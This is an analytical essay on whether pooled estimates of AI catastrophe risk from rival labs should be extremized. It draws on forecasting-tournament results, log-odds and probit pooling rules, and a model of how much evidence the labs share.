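# Whether to extremize pooled AI risk estimates when the labs share most of their evidence

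## What extremizing does to a pooled risk estimate

Extremizing corrects the average of several forecasts of one event by moving it further from a reference point, usually 50%. An average of 70% might become 80%, and an average of 30% might become 20%. The usual reason for doing this is that forecasters who each hold only part of the evidence are too cautious. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that each person allows for the information they lack. The average keeps that allowance, even though the group as a whole knows more than any member of it.

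Several rival AI labs might each estimate the probability that an irreversible step, such as deploying a system far more capable than any in use, leads to catastrophe. A regulator or board then has to act on a single pooled estimate. If the labs' numbers pool to 10%, extremizing can turn that into 2% or less, and the decision may well depend on which figure the regulator or board believes.

The labs' estimates must be of the same proposition before they can be pooled, and public statements about AI risk mostly fail this test. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of "p(doom)" from Elon Musk (around 20%), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (10% to 25%) and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton (10% to 20%), and notes that some people use "doom" to mean human extinction while others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. Suppose one lab gives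 2% to extinction and another gives 20% to loss of control. The two labs may agree about both risks, but pooling their numbers by the method described below gives 6.7%, which is not an estimate of either one.

The labs' own documents raise a similar problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) grades its claims in words such as "low", "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company has raised its grade for misalignment (roughly, an AI system acting against its developers' intentions) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". A LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, works through the argument behind that grade. Anthropic splits the risk into products of probabilities but mostly gives each term a word instead of a number. It also defines the harm narrowly, as a model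 with powerful access inside an organization tampering with that organization's systems or decisions in a way that makes later serious harm more likely. The grade covers only Anthropic's own models, so a rival's grade for its models would measure a different risk, even if both companies wrote "low".

The labs' estimates can be pooled only if the question names the system, the step, the safeguards in place, the harm and a deadline, and is conditional on someone taking the step. Without that condition, a lab that expects the regulator to refuse will report a lower number than a lab that expects approval, even if both think the step is equally dangerous. The rest of the argument depends on the labs having agreed on such a question and answered it with numbers.

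### Log-odds as a measure of evidence

The usual rule works on log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is about −2.20 at 10%, zero at 50%, and about +2.20 at 90%.

This scale is useful because evidence adds up on it. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives a medical example. A disease affects 0.1% of the population, which is the base rate, or the probability that a patient has the disease before any test. A patient then gets a positive result on a test that is ten times as likely to be positive for people with the disease as for people without it. The result multiplies the odds by ten, raising the probability to about 1%. In log-odds, the patient started at −6.9 and the test added 2.3, giving −4.6.

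Suppose two doctors now assess the patient. Both read the same test result, which makes it shared evidence. If one of them also takes a family history that the other never hears about, the history is private evidence. Suppose first that neither doctor takes a family history and both report 1%. A colleague who treats the two reports as two positive tests double counts the result, adding 2.3 twice and arriving at about 9%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) formally models the division between shared and private evidence by giving each expert a private sample of data and all of them one shared sample. A decision maker with access to everything would use every private sample and count the shared sample once.

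A forecaster is calibrated if her probabilities match how often events happen, so that one in ten of the events she gives a 10% chance occurs. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. If one in a thousand patients has a disease, a doctor who has seen no tests and gives every patient a 0.1% chance of having it is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help tell patients apart. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, note that averages of calibrated forecasts are under-confident, meaning too close to 50%. Extremizing is meant to correct this.

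### The usual rule

The rule takes the average of the forecasters' log-odds and multiplies it by a number a, the extremizing factor. For n forecasters with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the extremized estimate P satisfies

ln(P/(1−P)) = a × (1/n) × (ln(p₁/(1−p₁)) + … + ln(pₙ/(1−pₙ))).

With a = 1, the rule averages the labs' log-odds. If three labs estimate the risk at 5%, 10% and 19%, their log-odds are −2.94, −2.20 and −1.45. The average is −2.20, so the pooled estimate is 10%. If the labs' evidence and estimates stay the same but a is 1.73, the pooled log-odds become −3.80 and the pooled estimate falls to about 2.2%. With a = 2.5, the pooled log-odds become −5.49 and the estimate falls to about 0.4%.

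| Pooled estimate (a = 1) | After a = 1.73 | After a = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.035% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 19% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 97.8% | 99.6% |

The usual extremizing rule lowers any pooled risk estimate that is below 50%. (Some versions move the estimate away from a base rate instead of from 50%, and those can raise it.) The lower the estimate, the larger the proportional cut. A factor a of 1.73 reduces a 30% risk by a little over a third and divides a 1% risk by 28. The rule comes close to raising a small probability p to the power a, so it makes the largest proportional cuts to the kind of estimate that labs might give for a catastrophe.

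Alur and colleagues (2025), who use the correction in *AIA Forecaster*, a forecasting system built on language models, warn that it makes forecasts worse when they are on the wrong side of 50%. A well-informed forecaster may put a rare disaster at 10%, and about one time in ten it will still happen. In those cases, extremizing will have made the forecast worse by lowering it. Over hundreds of questions, gains elsewhere can outweigh such losses, but an irreversible step leaves no long run of questions over which to make up for them.

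Averaging log-odds has a strong effect even before any extremizing, because it gives very low probabilities a lot of weight. Neyman illustrates why this can be a good thing with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One person has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and each has all but ruled out the bed they checked. Averaging their probabilities leaves the third bed at 50%, while averaging their log-odds puts it at about 95%, which is far more sensible. With risk estimates, the same weighting lets a single confident lab shift the pooled estimate a lot. If one lab says 20% and another says 0.1%, the mean of the probabilities is about 10%, while the log-odds average corresponds to 1.6%. Extremizing by a factor above 1 then lowers the estimate further.

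Researchers have set the number a both by theory and by fitting it to past forecasts. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a one-parameter rule on more than 1,300 experts' forecasts of 69 geopolitical events. The rule beat several widely used ways of combining forecasts. The figure 1.73 is √3, which Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) derived in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* as a safeguard against unfavourable arrangements of evidence, and which others have since adopted as a default. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla found that factors of 1.50 to 1.55 best fitted 899 resolved questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. Sevilla also reports Neyman's view that the factor should come from data. Alur and colleagues found that 2.27 would have scored best for their system, but they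 kept √3 to avoid tailoring the factor to one benchmark.

Extremizing by the same factor can also make forecasts worse. Alur and colleagues applied √3 to the pooled output of ten runs per question and improved the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome (lower is better), from 0.1140 to 0.1085. A year later, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) multiplied the log-odds of a GPT-5.1 forecaster by a fixed √3, and its Brier score got 1.68% worse. The questions and the forecasters differed, so the two results don't isolate a cause, but they suggest that √3 is not the right factor for every case.

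### One coin flip or two

The clearest example of what a should depend on comes from Satopää and colleagues. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two people estimate the probability that it is two-headed. The base rate is 1/2. Each person sees one flip, and it comes up heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin lands heads half the time, so one head doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed, from 1:1 to 2:1. Both people report 2/3.

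If they watched the same flip, the evidence is a single head and the pooled estimate should be 2/3. If they watched different flips of the same coin, the evidence is two heads, which double the odds twice to 4 to 1, so the pooled estimate should be 4/5. The correct extremizing factor is therefore 1 for the same flip and 2 for different flips. The compromise value of 1.73 gives about 77%, which is too high if they saw the same flip and too low if they didn't.

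The person doing the pooling sees two reports of 2/3 in both cases, so they can't tell the cases apart from the reports alone. Satopää and colleagues conclude that the pooler has to assume something about who saw what. Knowing that both people are honest, competent and perfectly calibrated would not help, since this is true in both cases.

In a version of the example closer to the labs' situation, an AI system replaces the coin. The system is either safe or dangerous, with even odds at the start. A safe system always passes a certain safety test, and a dangerous one passes half the time. Two labs each see a pass and each report a risk of 1/3. The risk is still 1/3 if both are reporting the same test run, but it falls to 1/5 if they ran separate tests whose results are independent given the system's true state. A pooler who wrongly assumes the tests were separate will tell the regulator the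 risk is 1/5 when the evidence supports 1/3.

Knowing that two people saw different evidence is not enough to determine the extremizing factor. Neyman uses a variant in which a coin has an unknown bias, with every value between never heads and always heads equally likely, and the question is whether tomorrow's toss will land heads. Seeing one flip land heads again takes each person to 2/3. But if they saw different flips, the two heads together justify only 3/4, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.6. Adding the two updates in full requires the flips to be independent given the answer to the question, but these flips are independent only given the coin's bias.

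A second example from Satopää and colleagues, in which two forecasters observe independent facts, shows that the right pooled estimate can change while every report stays the same. In a version with numbers on the scale of the labs' estimates, two facts about a system are independent, and each is equally likely to be true or false. The first lab learns that the first fact is true, the second lab learns that the second is true, and both report a 10% risk. Each lab's 10% is an average over the two possibilities for the fact it has not seen. If the risk is 10% whether one or both facts are true, the pooled answer is 10%. If the risk is 1% when both are true and 19% when only one is, the pooled answer is 1%. If those two figures are reversed, so that the facts are much more dangerous together than alone, the pooled answer is 19%. In that last case, extremizing the two reports away from 50% would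 lower the estimate when it should rise.

Examples this finely balanced are rare in practice. Satopää and colleagues use theirs to argue for adopting plausible general assumptions about evidence, since anyone is unlikely to know its structure so exactly. More generally, Satopää and Ungar (2015) conclude in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that the average forecast of a team working closely together needs little extremizing, whereas forecasts from widely different sources need a lot.

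Rival AI labs share some of their evidence but not all of it. They look like separate sources because they compete and keep secrets, but they also read the same papers and run similar evaluations. If three labs each report a 10% risk, the regulator has to judge how much of their agreement comes from shared evidence and how much from independent evidence.

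## Why extremizing improves forecasts in tournaments

Most of the evidence for extremizing comes from forecasting tournaments, where the same forecasters answer many questions and are scored once the outcomes are known. Extremizing the pooled estimates has usually improved their accuracy in these tournaments. But it corrects several kinds of error at once, and some of them don't depend on how evidence is divided among the forecasters. The amount of extremizing that worked in a tournament may therefore be wrong for the labs.

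### Random error and missing evidence

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron and colleagues argue that averaged forecasts are too cautious partly because of random error. Probabilities stop at 0% and 100%, so someone whose evidence supports 10% has far more room to err upwards than downwards. Suppose three labs hold identical evidence that supports a 10% risk. One weighs it correctly and reports 10%. The other two misjudge it by 2 units of log-odds in opposite directions and report 45% and 1.5%. The three reports average 19%, almost double what the evidence supports.

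Extremizing that 19% by a factor of 1.5 brings it back to 10%. So an average of probabilities can need a large correction even when the labs all have the same information.

Taking the median of the three reports also gives 10%, as does averaging their log-odds. Baron and colleagues say that the effect of random error does not occur for medians "or, arguably," for mean log-odds. The qualification makes sense because errors cancel in log-odds only if they are symmetrical on that scale.

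Their other reason for extremizing is that each forecaster gives a less extreme estimate to allow for what they don't know. This reason still applies when forecasts are pooled by taking the median or averaging log-odds, because if everyone's estimate is less extreme, the middle one is too. The labs' pooled estimate is an average of log-odds, so the case for extremizing it rests mainly on this second reason, which applies only to the extent that other labs have the evidence each lab lacks.

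*The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors et al., 2012) distinguishes uncertainty that nobody in a group can remove from uncertainty due to one person's ignorance. Uncertainty about exchange rates is mostly of the first kind, and experts predict them no better than an average reader of the *Wall Street Journal*. Uncertainty about a rigged election in an obscure country is of the second kind, since somebody already knows the result. Pooling and extremizing can help a lot with the election, but less with exchange rates because the group has little hidden knowledge to recover.

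Uncertainty about the risk of an AI catastrophe probably comes both from evidence that only some labs have and from ignorance that all of them share. A lab may have seen its own system misbehave in tests that no rival knows about, while all the labs are equally ignorant of how such systems behave once they are far more capable. Asking forecasters which kind of uncertainty they faced did not help much in the project. Ungar and colleagues found that people were poor judges of how much they knew compared with the rest of the pool, and that weighting forecasts by self-rated expertise brought only a marginal gain.

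### Why averaging calibrated forecasts makes them too cautious

An average of forecasts can be too cautious even when the individual forecasts have no noise or bias. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in *Combining Probability Forecasts* (2010) that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts that sometimes differ is always uncalibrated and underconfident.

The proof for two forecasters is short. Let p and q be their forecasts, let m be the simple average of the two, and let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster is calibrated, Y averages p over all the occasions when she says p, so p × Y has the same average as p². The same holds for q. A little algebra then gives

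average of m × (Y − m) = ¼ × average of (p − q)².

If m were calibrated, the left side would be zero. The right side is positive unless the two forecasters always agree. Since m's long-run average equals the base rate, a positive value means the event happens more often than m implies when m is high, and less often when m is low. Moving m away from the base rate would therefore improve it.

For example, suppose a coin is drawn from the basket with a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and two people each see a separate flip of it. Anyone who sees heads gives a 2/3 probability that the coin is two-headed, and anyone who sees tails gives 0, because only the fair coin can land tails. Both people are calibrated. When both see heads, their average of 2/3 is too low, because the coin is two-headed 4/5 of the time. When one sees heads and the other tails, their average of 1/3 is too high, because the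 coin is never two-headed.

If both people had watched the same flip, p would always equal q, so the right side would be zero and their average would need no correction. The size of the error depends on how much calibrated forecasters typically differ across many questions, so it can't be estimated from a single pair of reports.

An important limit of the theorem for the labs is that it concerns averages of probabilities. The algebra does not carry over to averages of log-odds, which are often more extreme to begin with. Satopää and Ungar describe the underlying problem more generally, writing that weighted averaging "does not behave as if it collects information from the forecasters". An average of two reports always lies between them, even when they rest on separate pieces of evidence that point the same way and should take the estimate beyond both.

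### The Good Judgment Project

The largest test of these ideas came from the Good Judgment Project, a University of Pennsylvania team that competed from 2011 to 2015 in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The questions were geopolitical, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, which covered 199 questions and began with 2,246 participants. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different kinds of training and different working arrangements, including working alone, in teams, or in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens.

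Ungar and colleagues compared several ways of improving the average forecast in the first year. They gave more weight to people who scored well on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, gave less weight to old forecasts, and pushed the average away from 50%. The last of these helped most. They used a factor of 3 to 4, much larger than √3. A factor of 3 would turn a 10% estimate into 0.14%.

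Their results suggest that much of this large factor was correcting for random error. They extremized an average of probabilities, which random error distorts, and the plain median of the forecasts came a close second in accuracy. Baron and colleagues point out that comparing the two can help tell the effects apart, since the median removes the distortion from random error but keeps each person's allowance for ignorance. If missing evidence had been the main problem, the median should have done much worse.

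Ungar and colleagues did not expect an extremizing parameter of 3 to 4 to suit every problem, and suggested that a pool of identical forecasts might need no correction. But identical forecasts are a poor sign of identical evidence, since the two people who see heads on separate flips make the same forecast from different evidence.

In later seasons the project used much smaller factors. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports a factor of 1.5 for ordinary teams in the fourth season. The researchers fitted it to the three earlier seasons, after choosing how strongly to favour recent forecasts and accurate forecasters. This weighting had presumably removed some of the error that extremizing would otherwise have corrected. The factors of 1.5 and 3 come from the same project and the same kind of question, but a factor of 1.5 turns 10% into 3.6%, about 26 times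 the result of a factor of 3.

Satopää and colleagues tested their one-parameter rule on geopolitical forecasts, and the best factor was also above 1. According to Sevilla, √3 lies within their confidence interval for the best value. Their result does not show that separate evidence was the cause, because the parameter in their model stands for a systematic bias in individual forecasts, as the forum post *Aggregating forecasts* explains. The post adds that the rule beat the mean, the median and some more elaborate methods even though the model's assumptions about how forecasts are distributed were false for the real data. The rule's success therefore does not show that the model correctly explains why it works.

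Satopää (2014) infers from results of this kind that forecasters are more likely to be interpreting different parts of the evidence than taking noisy readings of one correct probability. If they were all taking noisy readings, the best pooled estimate should lie somewhere among their forecasts, but aggregates do better when they can leave that range. The argument is reasonable, though a group of forecasters who were all underconfident would produce the same pattern.

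Mellers and colleagues plotted how often the project's forecasters were right against how confident they were, and found overconfidence at every level. Forecasts of 100% made early in a question's life were right only about 70% of the time. Ungar and colleagues, however, justified their large extremizing factor by saying that individual predictions were too close to 50%. Random error could partly reconcile the two findings, since it makes some individual forecasts too extreme while pulling the average probability towards 50%. Either way, an underconfident average doesn't show that individual forecasters are underconfident.

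Confidence also hurt forecasters' scores on one question in the project's first year. It asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at around 20%, roughly the historical rate, and lowered their estimates as time passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as yes. Trained teams got a Brier score of 1.44 (2 is the worst possible), while untrained people working alone got 1.31.

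A steady forecast of 15% would have scored about 1.44. Extremizing it by 1.5 would have lowered it to 7% and worsened the score to 1.73. If the event had not happened, the same change would have improved the score by less than 0.04. The change improves the average Brier score only if such events happen less than about 11% of the time, which is the midpoint between the two forecasts.

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports a similar worry from an unnamed expert, who said that more recent data made the success of extremizing in the tournament look like a fluke. One would expect extremizing to produce small gains most of the time and big losses some of the time. The average score already counts the big losses, so this pattern alone doesn't make the method bad. But it means a few surprising events can determine whether an extremizing factor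 looks good, and a season of the tournament had only 85 to 147 resolved questions.

### 899 questions on Metaculus

Sevilla's test on Metaculus covers more questions. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, he compares ways of pooling forecasts by their log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what happened. Lower is better. He tested each method with and without giving more weight to recent forecasts.

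| Pooling method | Log loss, recency-weighted | Log loss, unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.392 | 0.439 |
| Median | 0.381 | 0.418 |
| Mean of log-odds | 0.370 | 0.410 |
| Mean of probabilities, extremized by 1.60 | 0.355 | 0.399 |
| Mean of log-odds, extremized by a fitted factor (1.55 weighted, 1.50 unweighted) | 0.350 | 0.391 |
| Mean of log-odds, moved away from 50% by about √3 | 0.351 | 0.393 |
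| Mean of log-odds, moved away from 36% by about √3 | 0.340 | 0.377 |

The gains from extremizing are real but modest. A log loss of 0.370 means that the forecasts gave the actual outcome a geometric mean probability of 69%, compared with 70.5% for a log loss of 0.350 and 71% for 0.340. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the log loss of the plain log-odds average by 0.040, twice as much as extremizing the average afterwards.

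The table also gives a rough idea of how much each of Baron and colleagues' reasons matters. Extremizing improved the recency-weighted average of probabilities by 0.037 but the average of log-odds by only 0.020, and the gap was nearly the same for the unweighted forecasts. Averaging log-odds had already achieved about half of the available gain. This is consistent with random error accounting for a good part of what extremizing corrects. The rest could come from private evidence or from a shared habit of caution among Metaculus forecasters.

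Sevilla chose the factors of 1.50 to 1.60 because they scored best on the same questions, so those rows slightly overstate how well the method works. The √3 rows that move the estimate away from 50% don't have this problem, and they score almost exactly as well. The best result, 0.340, comes from moving the estimate away from 36%, the share of the 899 questions that resolved as yes. Sevilla acknowledges that nobody could have known that share for certain in advance, though he finds some weak evidence that it has been fairly stable over time.

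### When forecasters share what they know

INSEAD Knowledge, the business school INSEAD's magazine, presents extremizing as an alternative to having a company's departments share their information in a common folder before forecasting. A folder takes time to run, and a department could put false information in it to gain influence. Extremizing is meant to estimate what the forecasters would have said if they had all the information, without requiring them to share it. It has much less to add if they have already seen each other's information.

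Members of teams in the Good Judgment Project exchanged news articles and explained their reasoning to each other, and they forecast better than people working alone. In the second year, forecasts made in the last week of a question had an average Brier score of 0.26 for untrained individuals, 0.16 for untrained team members, and 0.07 for "superforecasters", whom the project had selected from the previous year's top 2% and put into teams together.

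Many people have concluded from this that teams of top forecasters need little or no extremizing. AI Impacts, drawing on a seminar about the project, says that the aggregation algorithm helped ordinary forecasters most and that superforecasters were so good that it didn't help them much. In the fourth-season results of Atanasov and colleagues, the full algorithm, which combined recency, accuracy weights and extremizing, also improved on a simple average more for ordinary teams (by 11%, from 0.228 to 0.203) than for elite teams (by 6%, from 0.166 to 0.156). The fitted extremizing factor was 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for elite ones.

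The elite teams needed less extremizing than the ordinary teams, but they still needed some. Extremizing by a factor of 1.32 changes a 10% estimate to 5.2%.

It is harder to say how much of the difference comes from shared evidence. Both factors are for teams, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of working in a team. Elite forecasters were also more skilled and updated their forecasts far more often. And the researchers applied these factors to averages of probabilities, where random error matters. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) uses a model that separates bias, information and noise as routes to better forecasts. The blog Entropic Thoughts, summarising research that makes a similar split, reports that teamwork improved accuracy mostly by reducing noise, and that better information also helped only for forecasts of a month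 or less. Elite teams were even less noisy, so their smaller factor might reflect steadier judgment more than greater overlap in what they knew.

The elite forecasters also shared less information than it seems. They worked in ten teams of 12 to 16 people, and the competition gave each team a reason to withhold information from the others. Atanasov and colleagues think it reasonable to treat the teams as independent. The factor of 1.32 is therefore for a pool of ten rival groups that each shared evidence internally. The labs are more like such a pool than like a single team, although their researchers also publish papers that their rivals read.

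Prediction markets also spread information, because every trader sees the current price. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* found that market prices were more accurate than a simple average of polled forecasts, but that team polls were more accurate than the market once the researchers had weighted, time-adjusted and recalibrated them. When Atanasov and colleagues extremized the prices from a market of 122 elite traders by a factor of 1.32, its Brier score improved from 0.173 to 0.161. The best factor in hindsight was 1.75, which gave 0.158. As the factor rose, the scores varied more from question to question, and their standard deviation rose from 0.242 to 0.273 and then 0.301. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that the automated market maker may have been slow to move prices, in which case extremizing partly corrected for the trading software.

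Knowing that a pool is made up of superforecasters doesn't seem to be enough to determine how much extremizing it needs. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur and colleagues found that the best factor in hindsight for a later group of superforecasters was 1.72, based on their predictions on ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions. That is close to √3 and well above the 1.32 that the elite teams used.

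### Pooled language models

Pools of language models help test why extremizing works. Several runs of one model share the same training data and differ only by chance and in what each run looks up. If extremizing worked only by combining separate evidence, it should improve their pooled forecast little.

Extremizing helped a forecasting system built by Alur and colleagues, which ran ten times per question, with each run searching the news independently. Multiplying the log-odds of the runs' average probability by √3 lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, slightly better than extremizing the average of their log-odds. Alur and colleagues attribute the improvement mostly to individual runs hedging towards 50%. They say language models do this probably because of how developers train them on human feedback, so a model might answer 60% when the true probability is 85%. If they are right,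 extremizing would also help a single run, and we can infer little from the improvement about how much private evidence the ten runs had.

The improvement depended on matching the correction to the questions. Alur and colleagues also tried Platt scaling with fitted values, which multiplies the log-odds by one number and can add another. Fitting the values to other questions from the same benchmark lowered the Brier score to 0.1071, but fitting them to a different benchmark lowered it only to 0.1104, about half the gain. Most of the benefit came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. Moving a correct forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% improves the Brier score by only 0.000024, so good Brier scores are very weak evidence about whether the same factor is safe for a risk estimate of 1%.

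The same factor slightly worsened the pooled forecasts of Yuan and colleagues, who tried it to check whether better calibration alone could explain the gains from their method of making forecasts logically consistent. It also made the forecasts less coherent. Forecasts for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and the squared error on this test rose by 61%. Extremizing can amplify small inconsistencies between forecasts along with whatever information they contain.

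Recalibration can improve forecasts even without pooling. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied Platt scaling to each model's own probabilities. Brier scores fell by 0.077 to 0.102 for four models without special training for the task, but by only 0.001 to 0.007 for three models with it. How well the models ranked likely outcomes above unlikely ones hardly changed, so the gain came entirely from rescaling the probabilities. Platt scaling can also make forecasts less extreme or shift them all in one direction, so these gains are not evidence for extremizing in particular.

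Pooling seems to add something that recalibration can't. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) compared pairs of weaker language models with recalibrated single models. The best pair beat the best single model in most of the 16 groups of comparisons. The test may favour pairs a little, because the researchers picked the best pair by its score on the test questions and may have had more pairs than models to choose from. Even if the advantage is real, it could come from two models making different mistakes rather than knowing different things.

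A single correction may not suit all of one model's forecasts. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from the economic database DBnomics, so the paper allows a different shift for each source. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) argues that the right correction for a pool also depends on the base rate and on how correlated the models' beliefs are, both of which can change after the correction is fitted.

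It would help to account for each lab's hedging before asking whether the labs have separate evidence. Suppose two labs have the same evidence, which supports a 5% risk, but both hedge and report 10%. Extremizing by a factor of 1.34 corrects the estimate to 5%, even though neither lab has private evidence. If the labs were calibrated and the evidence supported 10%, the same factor would wrongly halve the estimate. A lab's forecasts on ordinary questions with known answers could show whether it tends to hedge, although it might not hedge the same way on catastrophes, for which there is no such record.

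Ungar and colleagues found that transforming individual forecasts before averaging them worked badly, partly because reports of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds. If no lab reports 0% or 100% and every lab gets the same factor, extremizing before averaging the log-odds gives the same result as extremizing afterward. If one lab hedges and another doesn't, correcting each separately is better than applying a single factor to both. Only evidence that some labs have and others lack can justify further extremizing, and the amount should depend on how much of that evidence there is.

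## How the right amount depends on overlap

In the coin example, the right factor was 1 when two people watched the same flip and 2 when they watched different flips. Rival labs share much of their evidence but not all of it, so their case falls in between. Satopää and colleagues' *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* presents a model that covers these intermediate cases and gives a formula for the factor. The formula depends on how much of the relevant evidence each forecaster uses and how much of that evidence other forecasters also use. Small changes in either quantity can change the factor a lot, and both are hard to estimate from a handful of reports.

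### A pool of evidence

The model starts with a pool of all the evidence that bears on whether an event will happen. Each piece counts for or against the event, and the event happens if the pieces in favour outweigh the pieces against. Anyone who had seen the whole pool would therefore know the outcome. For an AI catastrophe, the pool would include test results the labs already have, but also facts nobody can have yet, such as how a system will behave years after its release.

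In the model, each forecaster uses a fraction δ of the pool of evidence, and any two forecasters share a fraction λ of what each uses. If δ is 0.5 and λ is 0.8, each lab uses half of the pool, and any two labs have 40% of the pool in common. Both fractions refer to the evidence forecasters use, which may be less than they have. If two labs read the same paper but rely on different parts of it, they overlap less than their reading lists suggest.

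The pool consists of many small, independent pieces, so the total of the evidence in any part of it follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a variance equal to the size of that part. Centring the curve on zero means assuming a base rate of 50%. Satopää and colleagues chose this as the least informative starting point, though it may be far from right for a catastrophe.

A forecaster adds up the evidence she has used and asks how likely the rest of the pool is to change the sign of the total. Her answer is easiest to express as a probit, which, like log-odds, is a probability rewritten on a different scale. The probit of a probability p is the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a fraction p of the area to its left. Probabilities of 50%, 10% and 1% have probits of 0, −1.28 and −2.33, respectively. If her evidence adds up to X and the unseen evidence has variance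 1−δ, her probit is X/√(1−δ). This is how far her evidence is from the tipping point, in standard deviations of the evidence she hasn't seen.

A forecaster's estimates are usually close to 50% when their δ is small and near 0% or 100% when it is close to 1. At δ = 0.5, every forecast between 0% and 100% is equally common.

### What the reports can't recover

Satopää and colleagues compare an ideal pooled estimate, which uses all the evidence that any of the forecasters used, with the best computable one, which uses only the probabilities they report. The computable estimate is usually less informative.

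Suppose two labs each use half of the pool and overlap in half of what they use. They then share a quarter of the pool, each has another quarter that the other lacks, and together they cover three quarters. Someone with access to both labs' files could count every piece once. Someone with only the two reports can add them, which counts the shared quarter twice, or average them, which gives the private evidence only half its proper weight. No way of weighting the two reports counts every piece exactly once. The best estimate from the reports is as informative as a forecast based on two thirds of the pool, which is less than the three quarters the labs cover together.

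In this example, the labs' combined evidence supports a more extreme estimate than their average about 79% of the time. The other 21% of the time, it supports a less extreme estimate or one on the opposite side of 50%. Satopää and colleagues prove that, in any non-trivial case, the combined evidence supports a more extreme estimate more than half the time, so moving the average slightly away from 50% is more likely to help than to hurt. This partly explains why extremizing does well over many questions.

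### The formula for equally informed labs

The formula is simplest when all N labs have the same δ and every pair has the same λ. It has two steps.

The first step estimates the total of the pool from the labs' average evidence. If the labs had no evidence in common, their combined evidence would be N times the average. If they all used the same evidence, it would be just the average. In between, the best guess is the average multiplied by

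γ = N/((N−1)λ + 1).

The number γ works like a count of labs that share no evidence. With five labs, γ is 5 when λ = 0 and 1 when λ = 1. At λ = 0.75, γ is 1.25, so the five labs count as only slightly more than one such lab.

The second step allows for the smaller amount of evidence that remains unseen. A single lab has not seen a fraction 1−δ of the pool, but the reports together leave only 1−γδ unaccounted for. With less left to change the outcome, the same evidence justifies more confidence. Putting the steps together, the average of the labs' probits should be multiplied by

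γ√(1−δ)/√(1−γδ).

For five labs with δ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, the pooled reports account for 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.625 of the pool of information. The extremizing factor is 1.25 × √(0.5/0.375) = 1.44. Multiplying an average probit of −1.28 (10%) by this factor gives −1.85 (3.2%).

A probit factor is not the same as the log-odds factors used so far. Multiplying the probit by 1.44 has the same effect as multiplying the log-odds by 1.55 at 10%, and by 1.71 at 1%. The table below gives both factors for five labs whose reports pool to 10%. The last column shows the range that would contain roughly two thirds of the labs' reports.

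| δ | λ | Probit factor | Equivalent log-odds factor | Corrected estimate | Typical range of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% | all 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 8.6% | 7–15% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.14 | 1.16 | 7.2% | 6–17% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.32 | 1.39 | 4.5% | 4–20% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.44 | 1.55 | 3.2% | 4–22% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.02 | 2.43 | 0.5% | 3–26% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 6.9 | 19 | almost 0 | 2–31% |
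| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.73 | 1.96 | 1.3% | 6–15% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 6.7 | 18 | almost 0 | 5–17% |

When δ is 0.5, reducing the overlap from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the estimate from 7.2% to 4.5%, and a regulator is unlikely to know the overlap that precisely. An overlap of 0.6 gives an estimate of 0.5%, a twentieth of the uncorrected figure.

Satopää and colleagues give 0.75 as the lowest possible overlap (λ) for five forecasters with δ = 0.5, which would cap the factor at 1.44. Their rule is correct for two forecasters but not for five, because it assumes that overlap is smallest when each piece of evidence belongs either to all the forecasters or to just one. Overlap is lower if exactly two labs use each piece in one half of the pool, exactly three labs use each piece in the other half, and every possible pair and trio gets an equal share. Each lab still uses half of the pool, but any two labs share only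 20% of it, so λ is 0.4 and the factor is 6.9.

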